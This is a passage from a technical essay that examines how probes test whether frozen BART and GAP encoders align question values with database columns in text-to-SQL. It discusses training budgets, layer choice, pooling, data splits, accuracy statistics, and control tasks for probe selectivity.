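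Anyone repeating the experiment should fix the settings, including the random seeds, in advance and report them. Zhu and colleagues ran each of their probes five times with different seeds. Such repeated runs show how much of a difference between two encoders could come from the starting weights alone.

### The training budget

The published settings are enough to estimate roughly how far training could have moved the probe's weights. Spider has 8,659 training questions, of which Yu and colleagues took 1,659 from older datasets. The other 7,000, together with 1,034 development and 2,147 test questions, make up Spider's own 10,181 questions.

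If all 7,000 yielded an example, one epoch would take 73 batches of up to 96, and 100 epochs would take 7,300 steps. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, showed that a step changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. Over the whole of training, a weight could therefore move by about

$$7{,}300\times 0.00001=0.073$$

and only if every step pushed it in the same direction at full size. This is a calculation from the published settings and not a figure that Shi and colleagues report. Including the older datasets would raise the limit to 0.09. The real figure may be much lower, because many questions contain no value. If 21% of the training questions have a text value, as in the development and test sets, there are about 1,470 examples, which gives 1,600 steps and a limit of 0.016. The integers that Shi and colleagues also aligned would bring it up again somewhat.

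The estimate doesn't prove that the probes were under-trained, because whether the weights could move enough depends on where they start and how they move together. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, the weights of a linear layer with 1,024 inputs start by default between −0.031 and 0.031. A movement of 0.073 could replace any of these starting values, but a movement of 0.016 could not replace the larger ones. Many small movements can also add up. If the numbers in a value's vector have an average size of 0.1, and all 1,024 weights in one row of $W_v$ move by 0.073 in the most helpful direction, the projected number changes by about 7.5.

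The probe's training settings are still worth checking. Shi and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00001, to pretrain GAP, but they were adjusting weights that BART's training had already set to useful values, whereas a probe starts from random weights. Kingma and Ba suggest a default of 0.001, which is 100 times higher. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes for up to 100,000 steps. They halved the learning rate after any epoch in which the loss on development data didn't reach a new low, and stopped after four such epochs in a row.

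Under-training could also distort the comparison between encoders. If training stops early, a probe's accuracy depends partly on how quickly it learns from an encoder's vectors, which in turn depends on their length. Adam's steps don't grow with the gradients, so the weights move about as far with long vectors as with short ones. But if all of an encoder's vectors were twice as long, the same change in *A* would shift every score four times as much. An encoder could have higher accuracy after 100 epochs only because its vectors are longer. Rescaling each encoder's vectors to the same average length before training removes this particular advantage.

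The check takes little compute because the encoder is frozen and only has to process each question once. Dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) is turned off so that the encoder's vectors don't vary. For one layer, the averaged vectors of a value and about 28 columns take up about 117 kilobytes, or 0.8 gigabytes for 7,000 examples. The probe can then train on the stored vectors for as long as necessary.

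The loss curves can show why a probe's accuracy is low. With 27.6 columns, Spider's average, a probe that gives every column the same probability has a loss of about 3.3. If the training loss is still falling steadily at epoch 100, the probe needs more steps or a higher learning rate, such as 0.0001 or 0.001. If the training loss is close to 0 but accuracy on new questions is low, the probe has memorised its training examples, and a smaller projection or a penalty on large weights is more likely to help. BART's accuracy of 23.17% could come from either problem, or from an encoder that contains little information about which column a value belongs to.

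### Which layer

A parser normally takes its input from the encoder's last layer, so that is the right layer to probe to learn what the parser receives. It can be a poor choice for testing whether the alignment exists anywhere in the encoder.

Liu, Gardner and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each of the 24 layers of BERT-large. Accuracy at deciding whether two words were grammatically linked peaked at 89.62% at layer 17 and fell to 83.24% at layer 24. Accuracy at deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing was 75.93% at layer 17 and peaked at 81.14% at layer 21. The second task is perhaps closer to matching "republics" with GovernmentForm, but neither result shows which layer of BART's encoder is best. BART's last encoder layer feeds a decoder, whereas BERT's last layer predicts hidden words directly, so accuracy may not decline in the top layers of BART's encoder.

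Instead of choosing one layer, a probe can learn a weighted average of all of them:

$$\hat h_t=\sum_{l}\gamma_l\,h_t^{(l)},\qquad \gamma_l\ge 0,\quad \sum_l\gamma_l=1$$

where $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector of token *t* at layer *l*. Tenney and colleagues found that a learned combination of layers beat the top layer joined to the word embeddings by 1 to 3 F1 points on average. For Liu, Gardner and colleagues' grammatical-link task, it reached 90.09%, slightly above the best single layer. The weights $\gamma_l$ also give a rough indication of where the useful information lies. The mixture is the better choice for finding out whether an encoder contains the alignment at all. Training one probe per layer takes longer but shows where it appears.

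Layers should also be comparable across encoders. All four encoders have 12 layers and started from the same BART weights, but GAP's further training may have moved the alignment to a different layer. Comparing only the last layer could then make this shift look like a gain.

### How to pool

Averaging gives every token in a span equal weight. Because the score is bilinear, averaging the vectors gives the same result as scoring every pair of tokens and averaging the scores. In the worked example, "republic" alone scores 3 with GovernmentForm and "s" alone scores 2, which gives the 2.5 in the table. The plural ending counts as much as the stem, but this may do little harm because the encoder has already mixed information from "republic" into the vector for "s".

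ETA represents a column by the vector of its first token. This relies more on the encoder than averaging does, because the encoder has to gather the meaning of the whole name in that one vector. BART's encoder can do this, since every token can draw on those after it, but nothing in its training requires it to. First-token pooling would also be a poor match for GAP, because Column Prediction trained GAP's encoder using averages over each column name. Averaging may therefore favour the Column Prediction version over the other encoders, so it is worth trying both methods to see whether the ranking holds.

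Tenney and colleagues let the probe learn how much weight to give each token in a span. *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) describes such a probe in detail. It reduces each token's vector to 256 numbers, mixes the layers, pools each span by learned attention, and passes the result to a multilayer classifier. In tasks with two spans, each span has its own pooling weights. For column-value matching, learned pooling could give "republic" more weight than "s". But it also gives the probe more parameters to learn from few examples, and the gain is likely to be small because most values and column names are short.

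Any pooling method should use only the vectors within the span. If the probe also received the vectors of neighbouring words, it could predict the column directly from the vector for "arriving" in "arriving in ASY Airport", and its accuracy would no longer show that the encoder had put column information into the vector for "ASY".

### Splitting by database

A random split puts questions about the same database in both the training and the test set, so the probe could memorise some of the answers. Spider also contains paraphrases of some questions, and a random split can put one version in the training set and another in the test set.

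Yu and colleagues' split by database has 146 databases for training, 20 for development and 40 for testing, including those from the older datasets. They tested several parsers on this split and on a random split. TypeSQL, which did best on the random split, had an F1 of 52.4 there for the query's conditions, but 16.0 on the database split. A parser has far more weights than a probe and can memorise more, but a probe with half a million weights and a few thousand examples could well show a similar effect.

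For a claim about an encoder, the database split is clearly better, and the random split is useful only as a comparison. The difference between the two accuracies indicates how much the probe gains from having seen a database before. With the database split, common column names such as "name" or "country" can still occur in both training and test data, so accuracy on names that never occur in training is worth reporting separately.

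Choosing the layer, projection size and learning rate also requires data that is not used for the final score, because picking the best of 12 layers on the test questions would inflate the reported accuracy. If the development questions serve as the test set, some of the 146 training databases can be held out for making these choices.

### Proton: masking words instead of training a probe

Many of these decisions arise because the probe has to be trained. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *PROTON*, avoid this by masking words in the question and measuring how the vectors of the columns respond. Their method has no trained weights and needs no labels:

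1. Pass the question and the names of the tables and columns through the language model, and store the vector of every column.
2. Replace one word of the question with a mask, pass everything through again, and store the new column vectors.
3. Measure how far each column's vector has moved.
4. Repeat this for every word in the question.

In its simplest form, the strength of the link between word $q_i$ and column $s_j$ is the ordinary distance between the two vectors:

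$$f(q_i,s_j)=\left\lVert h_{j\setminus q_i}-h_j\right\rVert$$

Here $h_j$ is the column's vector for the full question and $h_{j\setminus q_i}$ is its vector with the word masked. If masking "republics" moves GovernmentForm from (0.5, 1) to (0.2, 0.6), the distance is 0.5. If Continent moves only from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0), its distance is 0.1, so "republics" is linked more strongly to GovernmentForm. Proton then rescales the distances for each question to between 0 and 1 and passes the word-column pairs above a threshold to the parser as links.

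Wang and colleagues got better results by mapping the vectors into a ball of radius 1 and using the Poincaré distance, which grows rapidly towards the ball's edge. The mapping keeps the direction of a vector *h* but changes its length to tanh(‖*h*‖). A vector of length 10 ends up with length 0.999999996, so long vectors need rescaling before this step, or rounding errors can hide the differences between them.

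In one of their examples, a variant of the republics question, string matching found no link for "republics", while Proton linked it to the government_form column. They show seven such examples, which they selected, and otherwise judge the links by how much a parser improves with them. With RAT-SQL and the Grappa encoder, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.1% on Spider's development questions, and from 49.1% to 62.6% on a version with synonyms in place of the words that match the schema. A stronger parser, LGESQL with the language model ELECTRA, gained only one point on that version, from 64.6% to 65.6%. These figures show that the links can be useful, but they don't measure how often the links are correct.

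A trained probe tests whether the value's vector can be matched to the column's vector, whereas Proton tests whether the column's vector changes when the word is masked. That vector can change even if the word doesn't belong to the column. Masking "average", for instance, might change the vector for LifeExpectancy because the question is about that column's average. Masking one token at a time can also miss values that span several tokens. If "United" is masked, "Airlines" may be enough to keep the column's vector from changing much.

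ETA shows that raw effects of this kind can be unreliable. It also removes one word at a time, but it measures the drop in a trained classifier's confidence that the question uses a column. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that these drops alone linked words to columns poorly, so they used the drops as training labels for the bilinear score.

Proton can be tested on the same labels as the trained probe by masking the whole value span and choosing the column whose representation changes the most. This requires no training, so the accuracy would not depend on projection size, learning rate or training split, and could not come from a probe memorising the labels. If both methods ranked the four encoders in the same order, that order would be less likely to come from under-training the probe.

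## Scoring the probe and comparing encoders

### Every value must be right

Shi and colleagues report instance-level accuracy, which gives no credit for a partly correct question. If the probe gets "Africa" right and "republics" wrong, it scores zero for that question, whereas per-value accuracy would give it one out of two.

If the probe picks the right column for each value with probability *p* and its errors are independent, its instance-level accuracy on questions with *k* values is $p^k$. A score of 23% on questions with two values then means *p* = √0.23 ≈ 0.48, so a probe that gets 77% of the questions wrong still picks the right column for nearly half of the values.

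The probe's errors probably aren't independent, because two values in one question share a database and a sentence. Per-value accuracy would be 23% if the probe always got both values right or both wrong, and 62% if it never got both wrong. The instance-level score alone can't narrow this range.

The conversion also depends on how many values the questions contain, and most contain only one. According to *ValueNet* (2020), which introduced the parser of that name, 3,531 of Spider's own 7,000 training questions contain a value, counting numbers as well as text. Of these, 2,494 have one value, 945 have two, 62 have three and 30 have four. With this mix, the expected instance-level accuracy is

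$$A(p)=0.706\,p+0.268\,p^2+0.018\,p^3+0.008\,p^4$$

and a score of 23% corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.29 instead of 0.48. Shi and colleagues don't report the mix in their test questions. It makes sense to publish both accuracies along with the number of values per question. Instance-level accuracy is closer to what a parser needs, since one wrong column spoils a query, but per-value accuracy is easier to compare across datasets.

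Other work on schema linking doesn't provide a common scale either. Glass, Eyceoz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL* that the field has no standard metric, and that researchers who report precision and recall measure them against different labels.

### What guessing would score

Yu and colleagues give an average of 27.6 columns for Spider. With that many columns, a random guess is right 3.6% of the time for one value and 0.13% of the time for two. On the mix of questions above, guessing would get about 2.6% right.

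The true figure is somewhat higher because databases differ in size. If half the questions concerned a database with 10 columns and the other half one with 45, the average would still be about 27.6, but random guessing would be right for 6.1% of values. Calculating chance accuracy exactly requires the number of columns in each test question's database.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline. A probe that ignored the value and always chose a column that often appears in conditions, such as "name", would do better. *TRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for frozen table encoders, therefore reports a dummy baseline beside a linear and a multilayer probe. In predicting column types, the linear probe beat the dummy by 0.65 on average and the multilayer probe added nothing, so most of the score came from the frozen vectors. Shi and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of BART's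 23.17% a probe could reach without using the value.

An upper bound would also help. Belinkov lists several kinds, including human performance and a model trained for the probing task with nothing frozen. For column-value matching, one could train the encoder and probe together on the same labels. If that reached only 50%, the best frozen encoder's 44.51% would be close to the most that these labels and this design allow. If it reached 90%, the frozen vectors would lack much of the information needed for the task, or at least not contain it in a form the probe can use.

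### The published accuracies

The second column of this table holds the published results. The other two convert them to per-value accuracy, assuming independent errors.

| Encoder | Questions fully correct | Per value, if every question has two | Per value, with the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 23.17% | 48% | 29% |
| GAP, masking | 32.72% | 57% | 40% |
| GAP, masking and Column Recovery | 36.78% | 61% | 44% |
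| GAP, masking and Column Prediction | 44.51% | 67% | 52% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that masked language modelling implicitly teaches the model to align values with columns, and that the other two objectives improve this alignment by giving the model stronger supervision. They also credit this alignment with improving the parser.

### Are the gaps larger than chance?

Shi and colleagues don't say how many questions they tested on. If they used Spider's 1,034 development questions, and half of these contain a value as in the training set, there would be about 520 before the aligner dropped any. The following calculation assumes 500. The standard error of the difference between two accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, each measured on *n* questions, is

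$$\sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)+a_2(1-a_2)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the difference between masking with and without Column Recovery is 3.0 percentage points. The measured gain of 4.1 points is therefore only about 1.3 standard errors, and a difference conventionally needs about 2 to count as significant. The last column below shows the result for 200 questions, roughly the number that would remain if only text values counted.

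| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard errors, 500 questions | Standard errors, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking over BART | 9.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Adding Column Recovery to masking | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Adding Column Prediction to masking | 11.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Column Prediction over Column Recovery | 7.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Based on these figures, masking and Column Prediction probably raise the probe's accuracy. Column Recovery may not, and the evidence that it does worse than Column Prediction is convincing only with the larger test set.

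The formula treats the two accuracies as if they came from different questions. In fact both encoders presumably faced the same ones, and a paired test can then detect smaller differences. Zhu and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores the questions on which both probes are right or both wrong. If *b* questions are right only with the first encoder and *c* only with the second, the statistic is

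$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. A gain of 4 points on 500 questions is a net gain of 20. If Column Recovery fixed 60 questions and broke 40, the statistic would be 400/100 = 4.0, which is just significant. If it fixed 110 and broke 90, it would be 2.0, which isn't. Only the individual predictions could settle this, and the published results consist of totals.

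Zhu and colleagues also measured how much test data such comparisons need. They compared BERT with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, at predicting a sentence's tense. The gap was around 3 or 4 points in most of their samples. Detecting this gap at least 80% of the time took more than 1,024 test sentences, and 4,096 were enough. When they compared BERT with a deliberately damaged copy, the gap was about 13 points and 256 sentences were enough. The gain from Column Recovery is close to the 3-to-4-point gap, and the gain from Column Prediction is close to the 13-point gap.

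The questions aren't independent, which has the opposite effect. Spider's development set covers only 20 databases, so 500 questions would mean about 25 per database, and a probe that confuses two columns will often fail on several questions about them. If results within a database correlated at 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 and the standard errors by a factor of 1.8. Masking's lead over BART would then fall from 3.4 standard errors to 1.8. To account for this, one can resample whole databases instead of single questions and see how much the gap varies.

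None of this accounts for variation in pretraining. Shi and colleagues report one accuracy per encoder, and a second GAP encoder trained with the same objectives but a different random seed might score a few points higher or lower. Supporting a claim about an objective, rather than about one encoder, requires several pretraining runs, which take much more compute than rerunning the probe.

### The parser ranks the encoders differently

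The next table shows the probe's results alongside Shi and colleagues' results with the IRNet parser. The parser scores are exact-match accuracies, in percent, on Spider's development questions.

| Further training of BART | Probe | Parser | Parser, with SQL generation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.17 | 68.0 | 69.9 |
| Masking | 32.72 | 69.7 | 71.7 |
| Column Prediction | not tested | 69.9 | 71.0 |
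| Column Recovery | not tested | 70.5 | 71.9 |
| Masking and Column Prediction | 44.51 | 70.4 | 71.6 |
| Masking and Column Recovery | 36.78 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| All three | not tested | 71.5 | 72.3 |

The parser does better with Column Recovery than with Column Prediction in all four direct comparisons, although Column Prediction scores higher on the probe. Adding Column Prediction to masking raises the probe's accuracy by almost 12 points but the parser's by only 0.7, and with SQL generation the parser gets slightly worse.

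These parser differences are too small to prove that the probe's ranking is wrong. With masking, Column Recovery leads by 0.7 points without SQL generation and by 1.2 points with it, or about 7 and 12 questions out of 1,034. The standard error of each difference is about 2 points. All four comparisons go in the same direction, but they aren't independent because they use the same questions.

A parser's accuracy also varies between training runs. When Wang and colleagues removed parts of RAT-SQL to test their importance, they reported 95% confidence intervals from ±0.8 to ±2.3 points on the same development set. These intervals presumably describe differences between training runs, because sampling of the questions alone would give about ±3 points. Even if two parsers each had an interval of ±0.8, the difference between their accuracies would be uncertain by about ±1.1 points.

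The parser results therefore support Shi and colleagues' reading, but only weakly. Scores from the probe and from the parser without SQL generation rank the four encoders in the same order, except that two neighbours are swapped. Of the 24 possible orders, 4 match at least that closely, so a match this good would happen by chance one time in six.

The overall difference between BART and GAP is better established. RAT-SQL scores 4.6 points higher with GAP than with BART on 2,147 hidden test questions, a gain of about 3.2 standard errors. GAP encoders do better than BART's on both measures, but further training changed many things at once, any of which could have helped the parser.

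Even with unlimited data, the two rankings could differ. Exact match compares whole queries clause by clause and ignores the values in them, and about half of the questions contain no value. Training the parser also updates the encoder, which can then learn an alignment it lacked at the start. Column Prediction may raise probe accuracy by marking which columns a question uses, without linking any of them to a particular value.

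### Does better linking make a better parser?

Experiments that vary the links directly give stronger evidence for the second half of the claim. In *Re-examining the Role of Schema Linking in Text-to-SQL*, Lei, Wang and colleagues built a simple parser with a separate component that predicts which words refer to which tables and columns. The parser answered 57.4% of the development questions correctly without this component, 61.4% with it, and 72.4% when they replaced the predicted links with hand-made ones.

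How much a parser gains from schema links depends on its design. In *An Investigation Between Schema Linking and Text-to-SQL Performance*, IRNet's accuracy rose from 49.0% with no links to 62.5% with hand-made links. Across all the versions tested, IRNet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.937 with the quality of the links. RAT-SQL gained 11 points from its own rule-based links, but replacing these with hand-made ones added only 0.4 points. RAT-SQL was also more accurate than IRNet (69.2% against 58.8%), although its links had a lower F1 score (58.1 against 72.6). Its rules find more of the right links but also many wrong ones, which the parser can apparently ignore.

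Both experiments changed links that the parser received explicitly. They show that alignment can improve a parser, which makes Shi and colleagues' explanation plausible, but they don't show that a parser benefits from whatever a probe can recover from the encoder's vectors.

In *End-to-End Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing with Auxiliary Task*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a parser with BART's encoder and had it also predict which columns the gold SQL uses. This extra task is much like Column Prediction, but its labels come from real queries. Accuracy was 70.0% with the extra task and 68.0% without it. The gain is in the direction we would expect from the probe, but it is only about one standard error.

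### Familiarity with the input format

The comparison between BART and the GAP encoders unfairly favors GAP, because GAP's training data had the same question-plus-columns form as the probe's input, while BART had probably seen few such sequences. Part of the 9.6-point gain from masking may therefore come from familiarity with the format rather than knowledge of which values belong to which columns. Shi and colleagues did not test this possibility.

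Freezing the encoder makes the problem worse. Training a parser can adapt BART to the new format, but training a probe leaves the encoder unchanged. If the column marker was a new token for BART, its embedding would have started random and stayed random. Every other token can attend to the marker, so this could add noise to all the vectors.

The parser experiments don't resolve the question. The encoder that Shi and colleagues trained on the prose around web tables also received text followed by columns as input, but it did no better in IRNet than BART's encoder, so the format alone evidently doesn't help a parser. But training IRNet could adapt BART's encoder, and the same encoders might give quite different results when frozen.

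A direct test would familiarize an encoder with the format without exposing it to the alignment. One could train BART by masking on the same two million questions, for the same number of steps, but pair each question with the columns of a randomly chosen other table. Probe accuracy close to 33% would mean that familiarity with the format explains the gain, while accuracy near 23% would mean that the matching pairs were essential. However, mismatched pairs may train the encoder to ignore the columns when it processes the question, which could push accuracy below what familiarity alone would give. Probing the encoder trained on web prose would take less work as a first step, since Shi and colleagues have already trained it.

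Familiarity is less likely to explain the differences among the GAP encoders, because all of them were trained on questions with columns. However, masking and Column Recovery alter these sequences, while Column Prediction uses them intact, as the probe does. This could account for some of Column Prediction's lead.

### What a low score means

Belinkov notes that researchers often take a low probing score as a sign that the vectors lack the property or hold it in an unusable form. This conclusion is particularly risky for column-value matching, because several steps lower the score regardless of what the vectors contain.

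Suppose a well-trained probe picks the true column for 60% of values. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the probe's answers match only about 54% of the labels. If every question has two values, the strict score is 0.54² ≈ 29%. A reader who sees 29% may conclude that the encoder encodes little information about columns, even though the probe picked the right column for most values.

Averaging over a span, probing only the last layer and stopping the training too soon can lower the score further. Given the number of training questions in *ValueNet*, each weight can move by at most about 0.037 during training.

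Label errors can outnumber the model's real errors. When Glass and colleagues compared their schema linker's output with labels made by simple token matching, most of the mismatches were faults in the labels. They then extracted the columns by parsing the SQL, which is also the safer method for a probe. Labels for values seem more reliable than labels for columns in general. Lei and colleagues searched for exact matches between values in the SQL and words in the question, and compared the results with hand-made annotations. Of the matches found, 99.7% were right, though the search missed 15.5% of the value mentions. Fuzzy matching should miss fewer mentions but produce more false matches.

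With the training mix, BART's score corresponds to 29% of values classified correctly, about eight times what random guessing would achieve. BART's vectors therefore probably carry some information about columns, unless a baseline that ignores the values scores nearly as well.

A positive control can help locate the problem when a score is low. One could insert the column's name before each value in the test questions, so that "republics" becomes "government form republics", and run the same probe again. The encoder then only has to connect two mentions of the same name. If accuracy rises sharply, the labels and the training are probably adequate, and the original vectors lack the information or hold it in a form the probe can't read. If accuracy stays low, the probing set-up may well be at fault, and the original score is weak evidence about the encoder.

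### Later uses of the task

No replication of the probe appears to have been published, and later work seems to have used the idea without reusing the test. The closest successor is *On Linearizing Structured Data in Encoder-Decoder Language Models* (2024), which probes the encoder of the language model T5 in text-to-SQL. One of its probes is trained to reconstruct the name of a table or column from its vectors. Another takes the vectors of two items, such as a question word and a table name, and predicts how they are related. The relations come from RAT-SQL and include exact word matches and membership of the same table. A probe can therefore do well on many of these pairs without the background knowledge that links "republics" to GovernmentForm.

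Column-value matching has also served as a training objective. Deng and colleagues trained their encoder, STRUG, to predict whether each word that expresses a value belongs with each column. A probe's accuracy on such an encoder would be hard to interpret, because the encoder was already trained on the probing task. STRUG improved RAT-SQL, but it was trained on two other tasks at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the matching alone.

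Like Proton, *AttnLink* (2026) can work without a trained probe. It prompts a large language model to copy one relevant table or column name, and measures attention to each candidate just before the model generates the first token. These scores rank columns by relevance to the whole question but don't match them to specific values, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracies from 2020.

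## Separating the encoder's contribution from the probe's

A probe's accuracy depends both on what the encoder's vectors contain and on what the probe learns from its training labels. Suppose the training questions often pair continent names with a column called "continent". A probe that can recognise the word "Asia" from its vector could learn this pairing from the labels, even if the encoder had never connected the word to the column. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the vectors preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

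Shi and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for their probe, but they don't use its control task. Their comparison with BART measures how much accuracy GAP's training adds. It doesn't show how much of BART's 23.17% accuracy a probe could reach with an untrained encoder, or whether GAP's vectors only make it easier for the probe to recognise words and memorise their columns.

### Memorising random labels

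A control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task, but random labels. In part-of-speech tagging, the real task is to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control, Hewitt and Liang drew one of the 45 tags at random for every word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word occurred. They drew the tags in roughly their real proportions, so that guessing would score about the same on both tasks. The encoder can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise a tag for each word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

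$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on control labels}$$

The second task was to find the grammatical links between words, where the number of possible answers varies with the sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules at random, instead of a fixed label: the word always links to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

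The probes were trained on 39,832 sentences, using vectors from the first layer of ELMo, an encoder older than BERT. All figures are percentages or differences between percentages.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
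| Grammatical links | Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Grammatical links | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Grammatical links | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

In part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The linear probe's result is therefore better evidence about ELMo.

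Even the bilinear probe memorised most of the random rules for grammatical links, the closest case to column matching. (The paper's text gives 16.7 as this probe's selectivity without dropout, but the results tables show 6.6 and, in a repeat, 6.7.) A bilinear column probe could therefore also memorise a good deal, though it would have only a few thousand Spider examples to learn from.

Dropout made the bilinear probe more selective but had little effect on probes with hidden layers. Restricting a probe's size worked better. In part-of-speech tagging, cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. For a column probe, the corresponding setting is the projection size.

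Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of two sets of vectors. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% with ELMo's first layer and 96.6% with its second, but selectivity was 26.0 for the first and 31.4 for the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe on both the tagging task and the control task. The same could be true of GAP's vectors compared with BART's.

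### A control task for columns

Databases differ in their columns just as sentences differ in their words, so a column control also needs rules instead of fixed labels. A value can't link to itself, because it isn't a column, but "middle column" can replace that rule. The control then takes five steps:

1. List every distinct value as it appears in the questions, such as "republics".
2. Give each value one of three rules at random: first column, middle column or last column. The value keeps its rule in every database.
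3. Replace each example's label with the column that the rule picks out. Leave the question, the column list and the encoder's vectors unchanged.
4. Train a new probe with the same projection size, learning rate and number of epochs, and score it in the same way.
5. Repeat with several random draws and subtract the average control accuracy from the real accuracy.

In a database whose columns are Continent, GovernmentForm and LifeExpectancy, in that order, the control label for "republics" is Continent if the word is randomly assigned "first column". If "Africa" is assigned "last column", its control label is LifeExpectancy in this database and whichever column comes last in any other.

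The table shows how to read the results, using invented per-value accuracies.

| Encoder and probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, bilinear | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| GAP, bilinear | 52 | 34 | 18 |
| GAP, one hidden layer | 58 | 49 | 9 |

With the bilinear probe, GAP leads BART by 22 points on the real labels and by the same amount on the random control labels, so the whole lead could come from vectors in which words or column positions are easier to recognise. If GAP's control accuracy had stayed at 12%, its selectivity would be 40, and this explanation would be much less plausible. The hidden layer adds 6 points of real accuracy but 15 of control accuracy, so the higher real accuracy is weak evidence of a more complicated encoding.

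Low control accuracy is informative only if the probe could have applied the rules. A probe that has memorised every value's rule will still fail if the column vectors don't encode which column comes last. One can check this by giving all values the same rule, "last column", and then repeating the test with each of the other two rules. A probe that can read the positions should score close to 100% each time.

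The split between training and test data matters even more. No probe can know the random rule for a value that never occurred in training. If a share *s* of the test values occurred in training and guessing succeeds with probability *g*, the highest control accuracy to expect is

$$s+(1-s)\,g$$

With three equally common rules, *g* is 1/3. The ceiling is 47% if a split by database leaves only 20% of test values familiar, and 80% if a random split leaves 70% familiar. A probe can therefore look selective under the database split simply because it could have memorised few of the test values.

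This problem occurred in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), which measured the selectivity of probes for 12 properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. For the properties that were statistics of word sequences, the test sequences never occurred in training. The control probes did worse than a constant guess, so their score was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

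A random split of the questions from the training databases suits the control better, provided that the real and control accuracies in the subtraction both come from that split. The database split is still the right test for the main result.

One can also prevent memorisation instead of measuring it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probed language models for how often a letter occurs in a word, and tested only on words absent from the training set. They argue that this makes a control task unnecessary, because memorising words doesn't help on the test. For columns, one would remove test values that also occur in training, such as "France" or "male". But a probe that has learned to match "Asia" with "continent" may still get "Africa" right, because "Asia" and "Africa" have similar vectors. This requires the encoder to represent something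 about word meaning, but not to have linked the value to a column in the input.

### Other ways to shuffle labels

Many recent studies use a simpler control, shuffling the labels of individual examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes of 13 language models got between 69% and 91% right on a three-way task with real labels, but only 33% on average with shuffled ones. Any probe should score near chance here, because the random labels in the training set have no connection to those in the test set. The control is useful for finding errors in the procedure. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that better-than-chance results on random labels usually come from a leak in how the researcher standardised or divided the data. However, shuffling individual examples can't reveal how well a probe memorises words, because a word no longer has the same label each time it appears.

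A better control keeps whatever pattern the probe might exploit and randomises the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed, and earlier positions succeed more often. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes the connection with particular questions. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

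For column matching, one can shuffle the real labels among the values in each database. Each column is then still the correct answer as often as before, but it is no longer tied to particular values. A probe trained on these labels can learn little except which columns are most common, so its accuracy indicates how accurate a probe could be without using the value.

### Control accuracy depends on the encoder too

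Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that control accuracy depends on more than the probe, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. Besides two ordinary probes, they tested a method that trains no separate classifier. They gave GPT-2 the sentence and the word in question as text, preceded by a trained prefix of 200 artificial tokens, and read the part of speech from the model's next-token prediction. They then repeated all the tests on a GPT-2 with random weights. The figures are accuracies in percent.

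| Method | Trained GPT-2, real labels | Trained GPT-2, control labels | Untrained GPT-2, real labels | Untrained GPT-2, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the untrained model, prompting barely beats always choosing the most common tag, which gets 12.6%, so by that measure it learns the least by itself of the three methods. Yet it has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which would suggest that it learns the most. All three methods also do much worse on the random labels when GPT-2 is untrained, so control accuracy partly measures how easily a probe can identify words from the vectors.

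Selectivity can be negative even when the vectors contain the property, so it does not measure the share of accuracy that the encoder supplied. In the Pythia models, Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity throughout training for two grammatical properties, the distance between linked words and a word's depth in the sentence structure. A word's identity was easier to read from the vectors than either property, so the random labels were easier to predict than the real ones. Selectivity still rose during training, and that rise was informative even though the negative sign was not.

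Publishing the real and control accuracies separately is useful because very different pairs of accuracies can give the same selectivity. The margin of error for selectivity should account for the uncertainty in both accuracies, as in a comparison of two encoders, and for the variation between random draws.

### Three baselines

A baseline keeps the real labels and replaces the encoder with something simpler. Each baseline below rules out a different explanation of a probe's accuracy.

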